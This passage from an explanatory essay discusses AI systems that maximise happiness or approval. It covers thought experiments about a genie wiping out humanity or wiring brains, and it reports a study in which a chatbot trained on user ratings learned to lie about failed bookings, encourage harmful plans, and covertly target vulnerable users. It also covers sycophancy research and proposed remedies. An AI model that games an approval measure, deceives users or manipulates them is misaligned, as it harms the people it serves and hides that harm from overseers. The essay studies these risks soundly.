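| Fulfilled desires | alter people so that they want only to lie on the ground | perhaps | the desires they had before |
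| Less suffering | kill everyone painlessly | no | their lives |

The genie could also stop trying to make people happy and instead fill the universe with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single moment of the greatest possible pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of such worlds as evidence that we value other things besides pleasure.

A convinced hedonist would disagree. If only pleasure matters and the digital minds really feel it, that universe contains more of what is good than ours. Our dislike of it may have other causes, as it may with the experience machine. But a designer who is only fairly confident in hedonism has a strong reason not to build the genie, because nobody could undo its work if hedonism turned out to be false.

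The systems in these cases have powers that no present system has. The cases show what a goal implies when nothing limits how a system pursues it, but not how likely anyone is to build such a system.

### Training on users' approval

Weaker systems can also learn to exploit a measure. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn its users' approval. The users were simulated, and other language models supplied their feedback. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They collected its conversations, marked the best-rated ones with a thumbs up and the worst-rated with a thumbs down, trained the model on these marks, and repeated the process with the new version. They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

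- a user discusses a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs;
- a user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool fails;
- a user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time;
- a user asks a political question.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and agreed with extreme political opinions. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead.

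The researchers then made most of the users with personal problems harder to exploit. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or relied on it too much. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. This is difficult to notice, because an inspector who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no vulnerable user.

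Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Asking it to write out its reasoning was no safeguard either, because the chatbot increasingly used that reasoning to justify whatever training had rewarded.

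Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users aren't representative of real ones, and that the situations about trying something harmful were unrealistic in that users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so. Approval also differs from happiness, but a rating of happiness given at the end of a conversation would share two weaknesses with a thumbs up, because it comes before most of the consequences and relies on what the user knows.

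HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science*, led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng, in which chatbots in public use tended to side with people who asked for personal advice, even when those people described harmful or illegal behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026), which follows users of personalised language models over time, cites work by Cheng and others in which several models gave more flattering advice than people did. In follow-up experiments, flattering advice could affect how people felt about their relationships. These findings don't establish that training on approval caused the flattery, though Williams and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on human feedback contributes to it.

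### Whether talking to an AI makes people happier

A chatbot can raise someone's momentary happiness without being trained on happiness ratings. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries. The chatbot group had three conversations of about five minutes each, while the journal group wrote for about a minute on each of twelve topics, including gratitude, regret and depression. Everyone then answered the question "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

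People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal for nine of the twelve topics. The benefit was about 7 points larger for unpleasant topics than for pleasant ones. The two groups' first messages were similar in length and tone, which suggests that the chatbot's replies caused the difference in happiness. The chatbot's tone was more positive than the user's in 90 per cent of cases, and in conversations about unpleasant topics the user's tone gradually became more positive.

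The study compared the conversations only with journal writing, so a cheerful stranger might have done just as well. Participants also rated their happiness straight after each conversation. The journal writers rated themselves happiest after writing about gratitude and least happy after writing about hurt feelings. A system that maximised this rating might therefore steer Ben towards the things he is thankful for, even if he urgently needed to discuss his troubles.

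*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, and the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and two weeks later. A summary of the paper reports no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

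The advice may still have been useful despite that result. A single conversation may be too little to change how someone's life is going, and some good advice, such as to see a doctor, may take months to help. But the two studies are compatible, and together they show that a short-term measure could mislead a developer, because a chatbot could get good ratings after five minutes and make no difference after two weeks. Immediate ratings are also much quicker to collect, so a developer will probably find it easier to train on them.

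### Making the measure harder to exploit

The most obvious remedy is to use several measures at once. Suppose an hour of flattery adds 3 points to Ben's immediate rating and nothing to any other measure, while an hour of real help adds 1 point to every measure. If the system maximises the average of two measures, flattery still has the higher average, at 1.5 points to 1, but with four measures help does, at 1 point to 0.75. But the measures may share a weakness. Once flattery has convinced Ben that he is fine, his sister and his doctor may believe him. The system will still ignore anything that no measure covers, such as whether what it told him was true.

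A second approach is to make the system uncertain about its goal, so that it treats ratings as evidence of what matters. Suppose putting electrodes in Ben's brain would do 100 units of good if only pleasure matters, and 1,000 units of harm otherwise. If the system assigns a 90 per cent probability to only pleasure mattering, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so it doesn't operate. At 95 per cent, the expected value is 45, so it does. The protection therefore depends on numbers that someone has to supply, and it can disappear as the probability rises. If the system learns from what people tell it, it might also raise that probability by influencing what they say.

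Muehlhauser and Helm favour a related idea, that the machine should aim at people's ideal preferences. These are much like the informed desires that might lead Ruth to want an education. Aiming at them would probably rule out the electrodes, but the machine's guesses about Ben would be as hard to check as its guesses about Ruth.

Aiming for enough happiness instead of the most can reduce the harm from rare faults. In the earlier example, the system that searched 10,000 options almost certainly chose a faulty one. If it had instead taken the first option that scored at least 2 points above average, the chance of choosing a faulty one would have been about 1.3 per cent. Its average true gain would have been about 1.3 points, slightly more than it got by picking the highest score.

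Bostrom doubts that a fixed target would restrain a very capable system. According to IEET's commentary, he argues that the system could never be completely certain of having reached the target, so it might go on using resources to make sure. Designers could let it stop at 95 per cent certainty, but the easiest way to be 95 per cent certain that Ben's happiness is at 7 might be to sedate him. There is also a moral objection, because a system that aims only for 7 has no reason to help someone at 7 who could easily be at 9.

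Designers could more simply set fixed limits, such as forbidding the system to lie, give drugs or touch anyone's brain. Hibbard's worry about loopholes applies here. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that has to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Muehlhauser and Helm add that rules can conflict or fail to cover a situation, and that every available action may sometimes harm somebody. These problems are worst for a system with many options. For a program that can only send Ben messages, a few clear rules may prevent most of the serious harm. Anyone who objects to killing one person to save five will think some limits are necessary however good the measure is.

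### Leaving the choice to the person

The remaining remedy is to let the system advise Ben and leave the decision to him. This answers an objection about autonomy that better measurement can't answer. Suppose the program correctly predicts that Ben would be happier in a different job, so it shows him his manager's rudest emails first and hides the friendly ones until he resigns. He finds a better job and is happier for years. Even though every measure is accurate, many of us would say the program wronged him by making a decision that was his to make.

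A utilitarian can reply that a good measure already includes the value of autonomy, because people generally like running their own lives and are upset when they discover that someone has been managing them. This works if Ben finds out, but if the program hides its interference well enough, he never feels managed and the measure records no loss. Hibbard argued in 2005 that letting people express their own well-being best respects their freedom. But Ben can be sincerely happy in the new job without having agreed to the program's methods.

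Leaving the choice to people has its own difficulties. Many participants in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the more painful trial, and Ruth may not ask for an education she can't picture. An adviser also decides what to mention and how to describe it. If three quarters of people follow a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes, it may have considerable influence over them even when they are free to refuse. But *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it gave bad reasons. Ben's choice would be more fully his own if the program explained its reasons and showed him the emails that count against its advice.

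### Happiness as a side effect

Even a system designed to benefit people, with an accurate measure of happiness, might make them happier by aiming at something else. According to the paradox of hedonism, people who pursue happiness directly tend not to find it. For example, someone who keeps checking whether she is enjoying a concert may hear less of the music. Hibbard cites a version by the Austrian psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, in which people find happiness by having a purpose beyond their own pleasure, not by striving for immediate pleasure.

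Hibbard thought such people fail because they give too much weight to the near future and misjudge what will make them happy in the long run. If that is the whole explanation, a machine that gave more weight to the distant future and predicted better could avoid the mistake. The paradox also mainly concerns the pursuit of one's own happiness. A good host aims at her guests' enjoyment and often succeeds, so there is no general reason a machine couldn't do the same for Ben.

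But some sources of happiness depend on why other people do things. Ben enjoys praise for his singing because he thinks the speaker liked it. If he learns that the program praises whatever raises his score, its compliments will probably stop pleasing him, and he may begin to doubt the ones he deserves. A friend who visited only to improve his mood rating would disappoint him too. The program could do more for him by helping with something he already cares about, such as preparing his choir for a concert, and occasionally checking that the rehearsals aren't making him miserable.
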